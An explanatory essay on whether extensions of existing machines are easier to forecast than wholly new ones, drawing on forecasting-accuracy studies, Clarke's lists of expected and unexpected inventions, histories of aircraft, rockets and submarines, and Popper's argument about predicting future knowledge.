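# Are existing technologies easier to predict than wholly new ones?

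## What counts as a new technology, and what is being predicted?

Technology forecasting means predicting what machines people will be able to build, how well they will work and when they will arrive. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) traces modern forecasting to *Toward New Horizons*, a survey of wartime inventions that a committee wrote for the US Army Air Forces in 1945. Governments and companies now use such forecasts to decide where to spend research money. Many forecasters assume that a machine that improves on an existing type, such as a faster aircraft or a deeper-diving submarine, is easier to predict than one with no predecessor.

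In 1960, jets with well over a hundred seats were already crossing the Atlantic, so anyone who wanted to predict a 400-seat airliner could start from existing drawings, fuel bills and runway lengths. They might get the year or the price wrong, but they had figures to work from. By contrast, nobody in 1894 had any particular reason to expect a machine that photographs the skeleton of a living person. Wilhelm Röntgen discovered X-rays by accident in 1895. The economist W. Brian Arthur (2007) recounts in *The structure of invention* that within two months Röntgen was circulating an article with pictures of the bones in his wife's hand.

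The contrast is striking partly because of the example chosen, since X-rays are famous in part for having been a surprise. It also depends on using both "new" and "predict" loosely.

### Six things a forecast can be about

A forecaster may predict that a machine is possible, how it will work, how well it will perform, when it will arrive, what it will cost, or what people will do with it. A forecaster can be right about one of these and wrong about the others.

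The idea of radar came early. The German engineer Christian Hülsmeyer patented a radio device for preventing collisions at sea in 1904, and Arthur notes that several people had experimented with primitive radio detection by the 1930s. But they did not know how to generate high-power microwave signals. British researchers solved that problem with the cavity magnetron, a new kind of electron tube, which Arthur considers their most important contribution, ahead of the idea of radar itself.

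The personal computer already existed when the firms that knew it best misjudged what it was for. According to the National Research Council, early forecasters of the personal computer, the mobile phone and the internet failed to imagine how falling prices would combine with network effects, the tendency of a product to become more valuable as more people use it. Xerox pioneered the graphical screen interface but never profited much from it.

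Marshall and Meckling, researchers at the RAND Corporation, which advised the US Air Force, made a similar division in *Predictability of the Costs, Time, and Success of Development* (1962). They separated cost, performance, date of availability and utility. As an example of a failure to predict utility, they cited American planners who were intent on building air-breathing intercontinental missiles around 1950. The planners did not foresee the hydrogen warheads that would make ballistic missiles much more useful. Even if they had perfectly forecast the air-breathing missile's range and price, they would have misjudged its utility.

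Performance, date and cost also trade off against one another. Engineers can usually reach a given performance sooner by spending more, or spend less by accepting a slower or heavier machine. A prediction of any one of the three is therefore ambiguous until the forecaster fixes the other two. Marshall and Meckling sharply criticize the phrase "technically feasible" for this reason. Knowing only that no physical law forbids a machine is useless to someone deciding whether to pay for it, and nobody can refute a stronger claim of feasibility unless it includes a cost and a date.

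That objection applies to missiles and bombers, but less well to the X-ray machine, because the whole question there was whether such a machine was possible. It takes little insight to see that an extension of an existing technology is possible, so a forecaster deserves little credit for getting that right.

It can also be unclear whether a forecast is about a component, a complete system, or a capability that some unspecified system will provide. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) distinguishes these three kinds of forecast. A capability here is something a machine can do, described so that someone can check it, such as carrying 100 people at 800 km/h. Someone who predicted in 1930 that passengers would one day cross the Atlantic overnight by airship was right about the overnight crossing, but passengers make it by aeroplane.

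The best forecasting method may depend on what is being predicted. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant influence on accuracy. They also found that experts did best at predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods did best at predicting when.

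### A scale of novelty

Writers on innovation have long contrasted "incremental" with "radical" change. Henderson and Clark (1990), in *Architectural Innovation*, thought two categories were too few. They classified innovations by whether they change a product's parts and whether they change how the parts fit together. For a maker of large ceiling fans, a better blade or a stronger motor is an incremental step. A portable fan has much the same parts in a new arrangement. Central air conditioning adds compressors and refrigerants, which require whole new technical disciplines. Henderson and Clark wanted to explain why established firms struggle with apparently small changes, so their scheme measures how new an innovation is to a firm. They also insist that the distinctions are matters of degree.

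Arthur instead classifies technologies by their base principle, the idea of using some natural effect for a purpose. He defines a technology as radically novel if it achieves its purpose by a principle not used for that purpose before, though he admits that some cases are borderline. By this definition, James Watt's steam engine was an improvement on Thomas Newcomen's, because it added a separate condenser but kept the same principle. The turbojet was new, because it replaced the piston engine and propeller with thrust from a gas turbine.

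Together these suggest a scale with four steps: more of the same, known parts in a new arrangement, a new principle for an old function, and a new function. An *extension* does more of what an existing kind of machine does, by the same working principle. A *wholly new technology* has a working principle or a function that no existing machine has. A rearrangement of known parts counts as wholly new if it does something no machine did before, and as an extension otherwise. The turbojet is also hard to classify, because Frank Whittle, one of its inventors, borrowed his candidate principles from machines with other purposes, so what was new was mainly their use in aircraft.

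The larger airliner sits on the first step. Other machines are harder to hold still, because each answers to more than one fair description.

| Machine | One description | Step | Another description | Step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid-fuel rocket | A firework with better fuel | More of the same | A vehicle that works outside the atmosphere | New function |
| Submarine | A hull, ballast tanks and a motor | New arrangement | A warship that can hide under water | New function |
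| Intercontinental ballistic missile | A rocket motor, a warhead and a guidance system | New arrangement | A way to bombard another continent in under an hour | New function |
| Jet engine | An engine for a faster aircraft | More of the same | Turbine thrust in place of a propeller | New principle |
| Laser | Mirrors, a light-amplifying material and a lamp | New arrangement | A beam of a kind that no lamp gives | New function |
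| X-ray machine | A discharge tube and a photographic plate | New arrangement | A camera for the inside of the body | New function |

The X-ray machine shows why a list of parts is a poor guide to predictability. Laboratories had the tube and the photographic plate before 1895, but nobody knew that the tube emitted X-rays, so there was no reason to combine them.

There is also no single correct setting in which to judge whether a technology is new. Teaching material from the Open University gives the example of the microprocessor, which is a radical invention in its wider consequences but only replaces one component in a room fan. A technology's importance does not show that it is new either. The National Research Council observes that technologies can overturn an industry without being technically novel, and that many do so simply by crossing a threshold of price or performance.

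All this lets a defender of the claim classify a technology after seeing whether anyone predicted it. They could call the rocket an extension of the firework if someone had predicted it, and a new kind of vehicle if no one had. A fair test has to classify each technology before checking how well people forecast it, using only what was known on the date of the forecast.

The best counts of wholly new technologies come from patents. *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (Youn, Bettencourt and colleagues, 2014) analysed US patents from 1790 to 2010, using the roughly 161,000 codes with which the Patent Office labels the technologies responsible for an invention's novelty. About 60 per cent of new patents combined codes in a way no earlier patent had, and the other 40 per cent reused an old combination. Wholly new codes were frequent until about 1870 and have since become rare. *Identifying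 the sources of technological novelty in the process of invention* (Strumsky and Lobo, 2015) likewise finds that invention has mostly been combination and only rarely origination. It also finds that reuse of existing capabilities has recently overtaken recombination as the source of novelty in most inventions.

These figures describe parts better than whole machines. As Youn and colleagues explain, nobody can patent a jet engine as a whole, only its components, so a machine with a new function can appear in the records as a combination of existing codes. Still, if origination is this rare, any comparison of the two kinds of technology will include many extensions of existing technologies and only a few wholly new ones.

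### Scoring the forecasts

The simplest measure is the hit rate, the share of forecasts that came true by the stated date or within a stated margin of it. For example, Albright's *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (2002) reports that a panel judged fewer than half of 100 forecasts from 1967 to be good and timely.

Whether a forecast counts as correct depends heavily on the margin of error allowed. Fye and colleagues accepted a forecast if the event happened within 30 per cent of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year. The horizon is the time between making a forecast and the date it refers to. A prediction made in 1990 about 2010 therefore succeeds if the event happens between 2004 and 2016, while one made in 1990 about 2000 succeeds only if it happens between 1997 and 2003. This means a five-year error is acceptable in the 20-year forecast but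 not in the 10-year one.

Kott and Perconti scored 81 predictions from the 1990s about military technology in 2020, letting experts give part marks between 0 and 1. They asked whether anyone had built and tested a working system, not whether armies had adopted it. The predictions were 76 per cent right on the average mark, 81 per cent right if a half mark counts as success, and 89 per cent right if it is enough that the research direction still looked promising.

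When a forecast gives a date, the error in years is more informative than a hit or a failure, provided that early and late errors aren't allowed to cancel out. If one forecast is ten years too early and another is ten years too late, their average error is zero. Fye and colleagues found that forecasters were as likely to overestimate the wait as to underestimate it.

Forecasters can also be judged on calibration. Of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster gives a 70 per cent chance, 70 per cent happen. If half of a forecaster's predictions come true, stating 50 per cent confidence in each is a fair admission of ignorance, but stating 90 per cent is serious overconfidence. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better. The forecasts made at 50 per cent would score 0.25, and those made at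 90 per cent would score 0.41.

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) searched for past forecasting exercises to learn from and found that long-range forecasters rarely state probabilities. Scorers sometimes remove the hedges that forecasters do include. Kott and Perconti, for example, turned statements that a technology might be available if research went well into assertions that it would be. The hedges matter to the claim because forecasters could know less about wholly new machines and also know that they know less. Their hit rate would then be worse for new machines, but their calibration would be just as good.

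Hit rates also leave out misses, which are technologies that appeared without being predicted, such as X-rays, which were missing from an 1890 list of coming inventions. Kott and Perconti did not count misses, and they call this a profound limitation, common to the whole literature. The omission affects the results for wholly new technologies more than those for extensions of existing ones. Suppose a panel predicts ten extensions, of which eight arrive, and two wholly new technologies, of which one arrives. The hit rates are 80 and 50 per cent. If six other wholly new technologies also appear, the panel predicted only one of the seven that arrived, but its hit rate for wholly new technologies is still 50 per cent.

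To count the inventions that forecasters missed, someone has to list the inventions that did appear, as the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke did with his lists of expected and unexpected inventions. Anyone who makes such a list already knows which inventions were surprises.

Even a complete count can mislead if the two sets of forecasts differ in horizon. Kott and Perconti's summary of Fye and colleagues gives a success rate of about 38 per cent for horizons up to ten years and 14 per cent for longer ones. If novelty made no difference, but four-fifths of the forecasts about extensions were short-range and four-fifths of those about new technologies were long-range, the hit rates would be 33 and 19 per cent. Anyone who ignored the horizons would mistake that gap for proof that existing technologies are easier to predict.

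Vagueness causes a similar problem. Muehlhauser compares a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 with a 1964 forecast that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988. A reader can check the first, but whether the second came true depends on what "reliable" means. Extensions of existing technologies tend to have an established unit of measurement. Machines with new functions often don't, so forecasts about them are more likely to be vague. A lenient judge will mark too many of these vague forecasts correct. A strict judge will exclude them, as Kott and Perconti did with statements too vague to assess, and keep only the novel forecasts that somebody had thought through. Both practices make new technologies look more predictable than they were.

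Difficulty also varies within each kind. It takes no skill to predict that next year's airliner will resemble this year's, and a set of forecasts padded with such predictions will score well. Muehlhauser suggests comparing forecasters with a naive baseline, such as one that simply continues the past trend. This is often possible for an extension of an existing technology, but a wholly new technology has no past trend of its own.

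### Three versions of the claim

With these precautions the assumption becomes three separate claims, any of which could be true while the others are false.

1. On possibility: of the machines that exist at some later date, earlier forecasters had named a larger share of the extensions than of the wholly new technologies. A test of this needs the misses.
2. On performance and date: at equal horizon and equal precision, forecasts about extensions show smaller errors, both in what the machine can do and in the year it arrives.
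3. On cost: the cost factor, meaning the latest known or actual cost of a project divided by an earlier estimate, lies closer to 1 for extensions and varies less from project to project.

Predicting how a machine will work belongs under the first version of the question, because a forecaster who names a wholly new machine usually has to name some principle for it. Predicting what people will do with the machine has no separate version, because usefulness can't easily be measured in the way the other things being predicted can.

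Marshall and Meckling assert something close to the third version, that estimates for projects that seek only "modest advances" tend to be better than those for more ambitious ones. But they study only what they call operational development, the work of building tested ideas into useful equipment, which includes a new jet aircraft but not the first jet engine. They are therefore comparing smaller and larger advances that build on tested ideas. Applying their finding to a machine with no predecessor assumes that errors keep growing in the same way when the ideas are untested.

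## Were aircraft, rockets and submarines foreseen before they were built?

People have mostly used examples to argue about whether forecasters can name a wholly new machine in advance. Many of the examples come from Arthur C. Clarke's *Profiles of the Future* (1962), which opens with two chapters on how earlier prophets went wrong. Arsov's *Quotes* (2025) transcribes long passages from a 2000 reprint and notes many places where the first edition differs.

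Clarke drew up two columns of sixteen entries each. "The Unexpected" lists things that scientists and engineers had already achieved and that, as far as Clarke knew, nobody had foreseen much in advance. Its entries include X-rays, nuclear energy, radio, photography, sound recording, transistors and lasers. "The Expected" lists ideas that people had entertained for hundreds or thousands of years. Some had been achieved, including automobiles, flying machines, steam engines, submarines, spaceships and telephones. Others had not, such as immortality, invisibility, levitation, teleportation and telepathy.

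Clarke's expected and unexpected columns don't match the division between extensions and wholly new technologies. He lists the first aeroplane, submarine and spaceship as expected, though each was wholly new because it did something no earlier machine had done. Many entries in his unexpected column depend on natural effects that nobody had observed until shortly before. If Clarke is right, people can foresee a new function centuries early, but they can't foresee technologies that depend on undiscovered effects.

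Clarke also sorted the mistakes of past forecasters into two kinds. In a *failure of nerve*, forecasters have all the relevant facts but refuse to accept what they imply. In a *failure of imagination*, they reason correctly from the known facts but don't allow for facts not yet discovered. The philosopher Auguste Comte made the second kind of mistake in 1835, when he declared that nobody would ever learn what the stars are made of. Clarke thought failures of nerve were more common and harder to excuse, and he took his best-known examples from aircraft and rockets.

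### Would Archimedes have understood it?

According to the writer Kevin Kelly, in The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions*, Clarke asked whether a brilliant inventor of the past would understand a machine on seeing it. He imagined showing a diesel engine, a car, a steam turbine and a helicopter to Archimedes, Leonardo da Vinci, Galileo and Benjamin Franklin. He thought the workmanship would astonish them but they would soon see how the machines worked, whereas a computer, a nuclear reactor or a radar set would baffle all four. Clarke does not seem to have searched old books for the earliest mention of each invention.

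Kelly calls this the "perplex the ancient" test and applies it to later inventions. He thinks genetically modified crops would surprise no one, because they are breeding by another means, while the ideas behind DNA fingerprinting would need a long explanation. The World Wide Web is the universal library that people had long wanted, but virtual reality has no good analogy. He concludes that people expect an invention when it resembles an everyday activity or fantasy they can already picture. Almost no pill would surprise anyone, even one that made people invisible, because everyone can picture swallowing a pill. Radar and atomic power are hard to picture because they work by invisible forces.

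Kelly's idea is plausible, but his test measures whether someone could understand a machine after seeing it, whereas a forecaster has to think of it beforehand. The test also doesn't reproduce Clarke's columns of expected and unexpected inventions. Clarke lists sound recording as unexpected, though Archimedes could have quickly worked out how an early phonograph's needle follows a groove and shakes a membrane. The telephone is on his expected list even though it depends on invisible electric currents. Kelly also relaxes the standard for teleportation, saying the ancients would grasp the idea even if they couldn't explain how it worked. By that standard, they would also have grasped the idea of a picture showing the bones inside a living hand.

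Simon Newcomb, a leading American astronomer, sorted some of the same inventions differently from Clarke. In *Is the Airship Coming?*, an article of September 1901, he imagined asking the wisest person alive in 1800 to describe the century ahead. He thought the answer would have included the flying machine but not the steamship, the railway, the telegraph or the telephone. Clarke puts steam engines and telephones among the things that everyone expected.

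### Aircraft

People imagined flight early. Fabius Maximus' *Arthur C. Clarke* reprints a passage in which Clarke quotes Roger Bacon, a thirteenth-century English friar. Bacon described fast ships with a crew of one, chariots that needed no animals, machines for walking on the sea bed, and a device in which a seated man would beat the air with artificial wings. Clarke comments that all of it has come true. He is being generous, because Bacon correctly predicted that machines would carry people through the air, but aeroplanes don't fly by flapping their wings.

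In 1799 George Cayley, an English landowner, sketched a craft with a fixed wing to hold it up, a separate means of pushing it forward, and a tail to steady it. Nearly every aeroplane since has had that layout. He published his reasoning from 1809 onwards, most of a century before Newcomb tried to show that the machine was hopeless.

Newcomb's argument of 1901 runs as follows.

1. Unless someone learns to control gravity, a flying vehicle must either float like a balloon or hold itself up on wings.
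2. A balloon that carried as much as a train would have a thousand times the train's bulk and meet a hundred times the resistance. It could never take over ordinary traffic.
3. A winged machine does worse as it grows. If a builder doubles every dimension, the weight rises eightfold but the wing area only fourfold. Thinner parts would save weight at the price of strength.
4. The same rule governs animals. The most numerous fliers are insects, and the series stops at the condor, which weighs much less than a man and reportedly struggles to fly after a heavy meal.
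5. The first successful flying machine will therefore be a watchmaker's work and will carry nothing heavier than an insect. To carry a man, engineers need a new metal or a new force.

Newcomb was broadly right about balloons, and the geometry in step 3 is correct. His mistake was to compare the two machines by wing area alone, as though both had to fly at the same speed. A wing's lift is proportional to its area times the square of its airspeed. A machine of twice the size has to lift twice as much with each square metre of wing, and it can do so by flying about 41 per cent faster, since 1.41 squared is 2. Flying faster takes more power per kilogram of aircraft, and petrol engines were just then becoming light enough to supply it.

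The scaling rule shows that large machines are harder to build than small ones, but not how large is too large. To work that out, Newcomb needed figures for lift, weight and power. Almost the only figures he gave were for the metal he thought was missing, which had to form a sheet twenty metres square and a millimetre thick that weighed no more than a ton and was as stiff as a board. An aluminium sheet of that size nearly meets the weight limit, at about 1.1 tonnes, but it would flop. Aircraft builders got stiffness from the shape of the structure instead, by stretching cloth over a light wooden frame and bracing it with wire. The Wright brothers' 1903 machine weighed about 340 kilograms with its pilot and had some 47 square metres of wing.

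Newcomb raised a further objection in the *Independent* on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wrights flew. Futility Closet's *Second Thoughts* (2024) reprints it. Newcomb asked how the owner of an aeroplane could ever land it, since only speed holds it up: "Once he stops he falls a dead mass." But the German engineer Otto Lilienthal had made about two thousand glides in the 1890s and had landed from nearly all of them. *Chanute Experiments* relates that experimenters in America began with weighted paper models, then dropped larger ones from a housetop with bricks in place of passengers. They tried full-sized machines only after Lilienthal had shown that it could be done. Newcomb had identified a real danger, since Lilienthal died in 1896 after his glider lost speed in the air, but several pilots had already learned to manage it.

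Clarke attributes all this to a lack of courage. But he also says that Newcomb clearly didn't understand the basic principles of aerodynamics, which is a plain mistake and fits neither of Clarke's two kinds of failure. Boldness might help someone who has the facts but is afraid to accept what they imply, but someone who gets the physics wrong needs to understand it better.

Newcomb called his demonstration "as complete as it is possible for the demonstration of any physical fact". When Harry Atwood flew from St Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* quoted the claim against him. Newcomb's 1906 collection, *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, had reprinted his case against the flying machine two and a half years after the Wrights' first flight. According to Clarke, he eventually conceded that such machines might be just possible,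 but thought they could never lift a passenger as well as a pilot.

That last opinion was a forecast about an extension of existing technology, and it was wrong too. A few years after the first flights, another American astronomer, William Pickering, dismissed as "wholly visionary" the idea of giant aircraft taking crowds across the Atlantic. As Arsov notes, Pickering expected aeroplanes to carry one or two people at enormous expense and to lose races against trains and cars. He lived to see them reach 400 miles an hour. Times Higher Education's *Galactic gadgetry* (1995) recalls a prediction, from a series of booklets by leading pundits of the 1920s, that flying boats with twenty engines would cross the oceans at a top speed of 100 miles an hour. Pan American opened its transatlantic service in 1939 with four-engined flying boats that cruised at nearly twice that speed. These forecasters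 already had working aeroplanes to judge from, but still underestimated how much they would improve.

### Rockets

Spaceflight had its theory early as well. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published the equation that governs every rocket:

final speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, so each further gain in speed takes more fuel than the last. To leave the Earth for good, a craft needs a speed of about 11.2 kilometres a second. If the exhaust leaves at 3 kilometres a second, the starting mass must be about 42 times the final mass, before any allowance for gravity and air resistance. That ratio is hard to reach, but engineers can do it by stacking rockets and dropping each one as it empties.

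The American physicist Robert Goddard reached similar conclusions independently and published them through the Smithsonian Institution in 1919. In January 1920 an editorial in the *New York Times* mocked him for thinking a rocket could work in empty space, where it would supposedly have nothing to push against. A rocket pushes against its own exhaust, and Goddard had already measured the thrust of small rockets in a vacuum. The newspaper printed a correction in July 1969, while the first crew to land on the Moon was on its way.

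A. W. Bickerton, a professor whom Clarke quotes, wrongly concluded in 1926 that escaping the Earth by rocket was basically impossible. He calculated that a gram of matter needs 15,180 calories to escape, while a gram of nitroglycerine, the most violent explosive he could name, holds fewer than 1,500. He reasoned that the explosive could not even lift itself. His numbers are fair, but the fuel doesn't have to escape. It burns near the ground and passes its energy to the payload, so the shortfall means only that the rocket needs at least ten kilograms of explosive for each kilogram it sends away, and in practice much more. Clarke adds that kerosene burned with liquid oxygen yields far more energy for its weight than nitroglycerine, as Tsiolkovsky and Goddard had pointed out years before. In 1959 the Soviet probe Lunik II burned several hundred tons of that mixture to put half a ton on the Moon.

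Some famous dismissals of spaceflight look less mistaken in context. The astronomer Richard Woolley did dismiss rockets in 1936, when he reviewed a book on them for *Nature* and judged the whole procedure "essentially impracticable". In 1956, a year before Sputnik, reporters quoted him as saying that space travel was "utter bilge". Arsov explains that he was apparently talking about sensational newspaper stories, and that Clarke later admitted the misquotation.

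Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war, knew far more about weapons than either astronomer. In December 1945 he told a Senate committee that people should stop talking about a rocket that could carry an atomic bomb 3,000 miles and land it on a chosen city. "I feel confident that it will not be done for a very long period," he said. Germany had begun firing the V-2, which had a range of 200 miles, the previous year.

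The difficulty was weight. During a Lords debate that May, Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, had worked out in his head that a very long-range rocket would have to be more than nine-tenths fuel, leaving almost nothing for the warhead. An atomic bomb weighed about five tons. Clarke estimated that carrying one between continents would take a rocket of about 200 tons, compared with fourteen for the V-2. American planners saw the figure and largely dropped the idea for nearly five years, until hydrogen bombs made a much lighter warhead seem possible. Soviet engineers built the big rocket anyway and flew it over intercontinental range in August 1957.

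The first Soviet missile came less than twelve years after Bush's prediction. That may not refute him, because he never said how long "a very long period" was. He had also specified a precise weapon, and the Soviet missile was not precise. Sceptical predictions can be as hard to test as visionary ones. His advice that the public should leave such rockets out of its thinking was still bad, and it concerned a machine that was in most respects a bigger V-2.

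### Submarines

Submarines already existed when the best-known doubts about them appeared. Cornelis Drebbel, a Dutch inventor, tested one on the Thames around 1620, and an American one attacked a British warship in 1776. When Jules Verne published *Twenty Thousand Leagues Under the Seas* in 1870, the French navy had recently tested a submarine driven by compressed air. Verne's *Nautilus* was larger, ran on electricity and could travel the oceans for months. This was a very bold extension of existing technology, since real submarines did not match its endurance until they carried nuclear reactors in the 1950s.

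H. G. Wells, now remembered as a prophet, did not foresee how effective submarines would be. In September 1914 a single German submarine sank three British cruisers in the North Sea in less than two hours, but in *Anticipations* (1901) Wells had written that his imagination refused to see a submarine do anything but "suffocate its crew and founder at sea". He expected bad air to sicken the crew. The boat would be practically blind, and he compared firing its torpedoes to shooting at a charging elephant after being spun round in a blindfold. He also thought that fast ships would chase it by its trail of bubbles and that any hit would kill everyone inside. At most, he thought, it might do some harm in rivers and harbours.

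The story-writer George Griffith took the submarine's blindness as seriously as Wells did, but looked for a way round it. In *The Raid of Le Vengeur* (Griffith, 1901), a Frenchman thinks of surrounding the boat with electric threads, up to a hundred metres long, that would detect the magnetism of nearby steel ships. Navies solved the problem with the periscope, and later by listening. Griffith guessed the wrong device, but he treated blindness as a defect of current submarines that engineers might fix, while Wells treated it as permanent.

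In the same book, Wells named Lilienthal and other experimenters and concluded that a machine would fly and come home safely "very probably before 1950". He was right about the aeroplane before it existed, yet wrong about the submarine, which was already in use. We would expect the reverse if existing technologies were easier to predict. But the aeroplane forecast was less accurate than this comparison suggests, because Wells allowed half a century for something that took two years. He was also vague about mechanism, and the aerial warships he described at length were winged craft held up by gas-bags, with steel rams for slashing enemy balloons.

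### Lists made afterwards

People imagined flying, space travel and underwater travel long before anyone could build the machines, and for flight and spaceflight somebody published a sound principle decades ahead. Cayley's sketch came 104 years before the Wrights flew, and Tsiolkovsky's equation came 54 years before Sputnik. The well-informed doubters wrote much closer to the event and were wrong about whether the machine could be built, how soon, or how useful it would be. But Clarke chose most of these cases knowing how they had turned out.

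Clarke's unexpected column could include only things that already existed, while his expected column could include anything people had long dreamed of. Of the sixteen expected entries, six plainly exist as machines, and physicists achieved a seventh, the transmutation of elements, in 1919. Death rays and artificial life are arguable. The remaining seven, from teleportation to talking with the dead, have not been achieved. About half of these long-imagined things have therefore been realized, but that share means little, because Clarke says he made the column deliberately provocative, and he could have lowered the share by adding more fantasies. At least six entries in the unexpected column, among them relativity and the ionosphere, are theories or discoveries about nature rather than inventions.

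A prediction of a "flying machine" is also easy to fulfil, because the phrase covers Bacon's flapping wings, the balloon, the airship, the helicopter and the jet. Anyone who made one before 1783, when people first went up in a balloon, was bound to be right in some sense, since the phrase includes no speed, load or date that could prove it wrong. Cayley's fixed wing with separate propulsion is a real prediction because it rules out other designs, including Bacon's. By that stricter standard, aircraft were foreseen one century ahead rather than more than six.

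The well-known quotations from doubters are selected in a similar way, because people rarely collect the ones that proved correct. Newcomb recalled in a 1901 article that Congress had paid for a party to go to Texas and try to bring down rain by exploding dynamite in the sky. Scientists who called the plan absurd were ridiculed, but they were right. Clarke concluded from his collection of quotations that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is impossible, he is very probably wrong. But a collection of famous errors can't show how often such scientists are wrong, because it leaves out the times they were right.

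Newcomb drew the opposite lesson from the same kind of evidence. He argued that inventors do not solve the problems people have studied longest, so the new century would bring surprises instead of the airship. He was right to expect surprises, but he had no grounds for thinking that they would rule out the airship.

### Clarke's own dates

Clarke also made dated forecasts, which are a fairer test because he wrote them down in advance. In his first novel, written in 1947, he gave years for three steps into space. The 1962 book ends with a chart of forecasts that runs to 2100. A review reposted on SwayBlog as *Profiles of the Future by Arthur C Clarke review* checks some of the chart's entries, and the forum user tinerj lists others. One of them dates Clarke's "global library" to 2000 and the other to 2010. In a talk on life in 2001, given in about 1970, Clarke also predicted a home console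 for news and video calls within ten years, servants bred from chimpanzees, and machines more intelligent than humans.

The table classifies each forecast by what existed when he made it. The three from 1947 count as extensions of the V-2, though a strict judge could call reaching orbit a new function.

| Forecast | Made | Kind | Date given | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First object to hit the Moon | 1947 | Extension | 1959 | 1959 |
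| People in orbit | 1947 | Extension | 1970 | 1961 |
| People on the Moon | 1947 | Extension | 1978 | 1969 |
| Personal radio telephone | 1962 | Extension | 1990 | On sale in the 1980s |
| Translating machines | 1962 | Extension | 1970 | Poor until the 2000s |
| People on Mars and Venus | 1962 | Extension | 1980 | Not yet |
| Home console with camera | about 1970 | Extension | about 1980 | Common after about 2000 |
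| Key to whale and dolphin languages | 1962 | Wholly new | 1970 | Not by 2020 |
| Fusion power | 1962 | Wholly new | 1990 | Not by 2020 |
| Chimpanzee servants | about 1970 | Wholly new | 2001 | No |
| Ultra-intelligent machines | about 1970 | Wholly new | 2001 | Not by 2001 |

Fye and colleagues allow a forecast to miss its date by up to 30 per cent of the horizon, early or late. By that standard, three of the seven extensions of existing technology succeed: the Moon impact, the radio telephone and, by a few months, the Moon landing. None of the four forecasts of wholly new technologies does. This weakly supports the usual assumption that extensions are easier to predict, but if the three successes were spread at random among the eleven forecasts, all three would be extensions about one time in five. The eleven are also the forecasts that the forecaster and later readers found worth recalling.

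Some of the entries were marked generously and others harshly. tinerj gives the 1980 entry only as "planetary landings". The reviewer takes this to mean crewed landings and counts it as a failure, but uncrewed probes had landed on both Venus and Mars by 1976. Clarke's prediction of the radio telephone was more detailed than its one-line entry suggests. According to NASA, he had described in a 1959 essay a transceiver small enough for everyone to carry, which could call anyone on Earth and show its owner's exact position. He predicted the video telephone more than once, and Gizmodo's *In 1975, Arthur C. Clarke Predicted Flying Cars and Smarter Pets* rates the version he dated to 1991–2000 as right or mostly right.

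Clarke's dates for the wholly new machines were less stable. His 1962 chart put machine intelligence beyond the human level at 2080, but about eight years later he thought 2001 probable. His 1947 dates for people reaching orbit and the Moon were both nine years too late, while his 1962 date for a landing on Mars was decades too early. The engineering principle of rockets stayed the same throughout, but their funding changed. Clarke admitted that he and the other early champions of spaceflight had underestimated its cost, and thought that the true figure would have discouraged them completely in the 1930s. Cold War budgets then brought the Moon landing sooner than he had predicted. In his 1999 foreword he wrote that he had never imagined people would reach the Moon and then abandon it, and that the date of their return would depend on politics and economics as much as on technology.

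## Is there a reason in principle why new inventions cannot be predicted?

George Cayley drew a recognisable aeroplane a century before the Wright brothers flew one, so people can sometimes describe a wholly new machine long before it exists. But the philosophers Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre argued that nobody can predict certain kinds of new knowledge. They were writing more about history and society than about machines. If their arguments hold for inventions too, what Clarke called a failure of imagination is sometimes unavoidable, however good the forecasting method.

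### Popper on tomorrow's knowledge

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), Popper attacked the belief that history follows laws from which scholars can work out its next stages. He called this belief historicism and counted Marx among its followers. A blog post, *Can we predict the future course of history?*, sets out the five steps of the refutation in his preface:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
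2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no science of history can make predictions as physics does.
5. Therefore historicism fails.

*Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"* (McDonough, 2021) illustrates the reasoning with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from the population trends and farming methods of his day. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about growing food.

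The argument depends almost entirely on the premise that we cannot predict future scientific knowledge. Popper defended it briefly by saying that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". If a chemist already knows, with good reasons, that a certain compound cures malaria, the discovery has already been made and there is nothing left to predict.

Popper admitted that this was not a logical proof. In *The Open Universe* (1982), he published a longer argument that no scientist or calculating machine can predict its own future results by scientific methods. The predictor would have to work through everything that leads to those results, and would finish too late for the answer to count as a prediction. He applied the same reasoning to a whole society of scientists who learn from one another.

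Even if the proof is sound, it rules out much less than it seems to, because people can know that they will learn something before they know what it is. In 1961 two American mathematicians used a computer to calculate pi to 100,000 decimal places. Anyone could then have predicted that a faster computer would reach the millionth place, as one did in 1973, without knowing which digit it would find.

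David Gordon makes a more direct objection in Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History*. He thinks Popper made the premise true by definition. If "future knowledge" means whatever people will know later and don't know now, then nobody has it now, but this doesn't show that any such knowledge is coming. Gordon compares Popper to a professor who tells a class that they will fail some exam questions, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. This is a fair criticism of Popper's claim to have settled the matter by logic alone. It doesn't refute the more modest claim, and Gordon would bet that things unknown today will influence history.

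Gordon also mentions a reply that he chooses not to rely on, although it matters more for technology. Early in the twentieth century, some people predicted television without knowing how to make a television set. In a 1908 letter to *Nature*, the Scottish engineer Alan Campbell-Swinton proposed that television could work by using cathode-ray tubes at both the transmitting and receiving ends. He had foreseen what the device would do and much of how it would work, but he noted that nobody had yet devised a good enough transmitter.

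Popper accepted some kinds of prediction. According to the Mises Institute, the kind of scientific prediction he approved of has the form "if you want A, do B". He also pointed out that physicists can restate any law of nature as a statement that some machine cannot be built. For example, the conservation of energy means that nobody can build a perpetual motion machine, which is a very safe forecast about every future invention.

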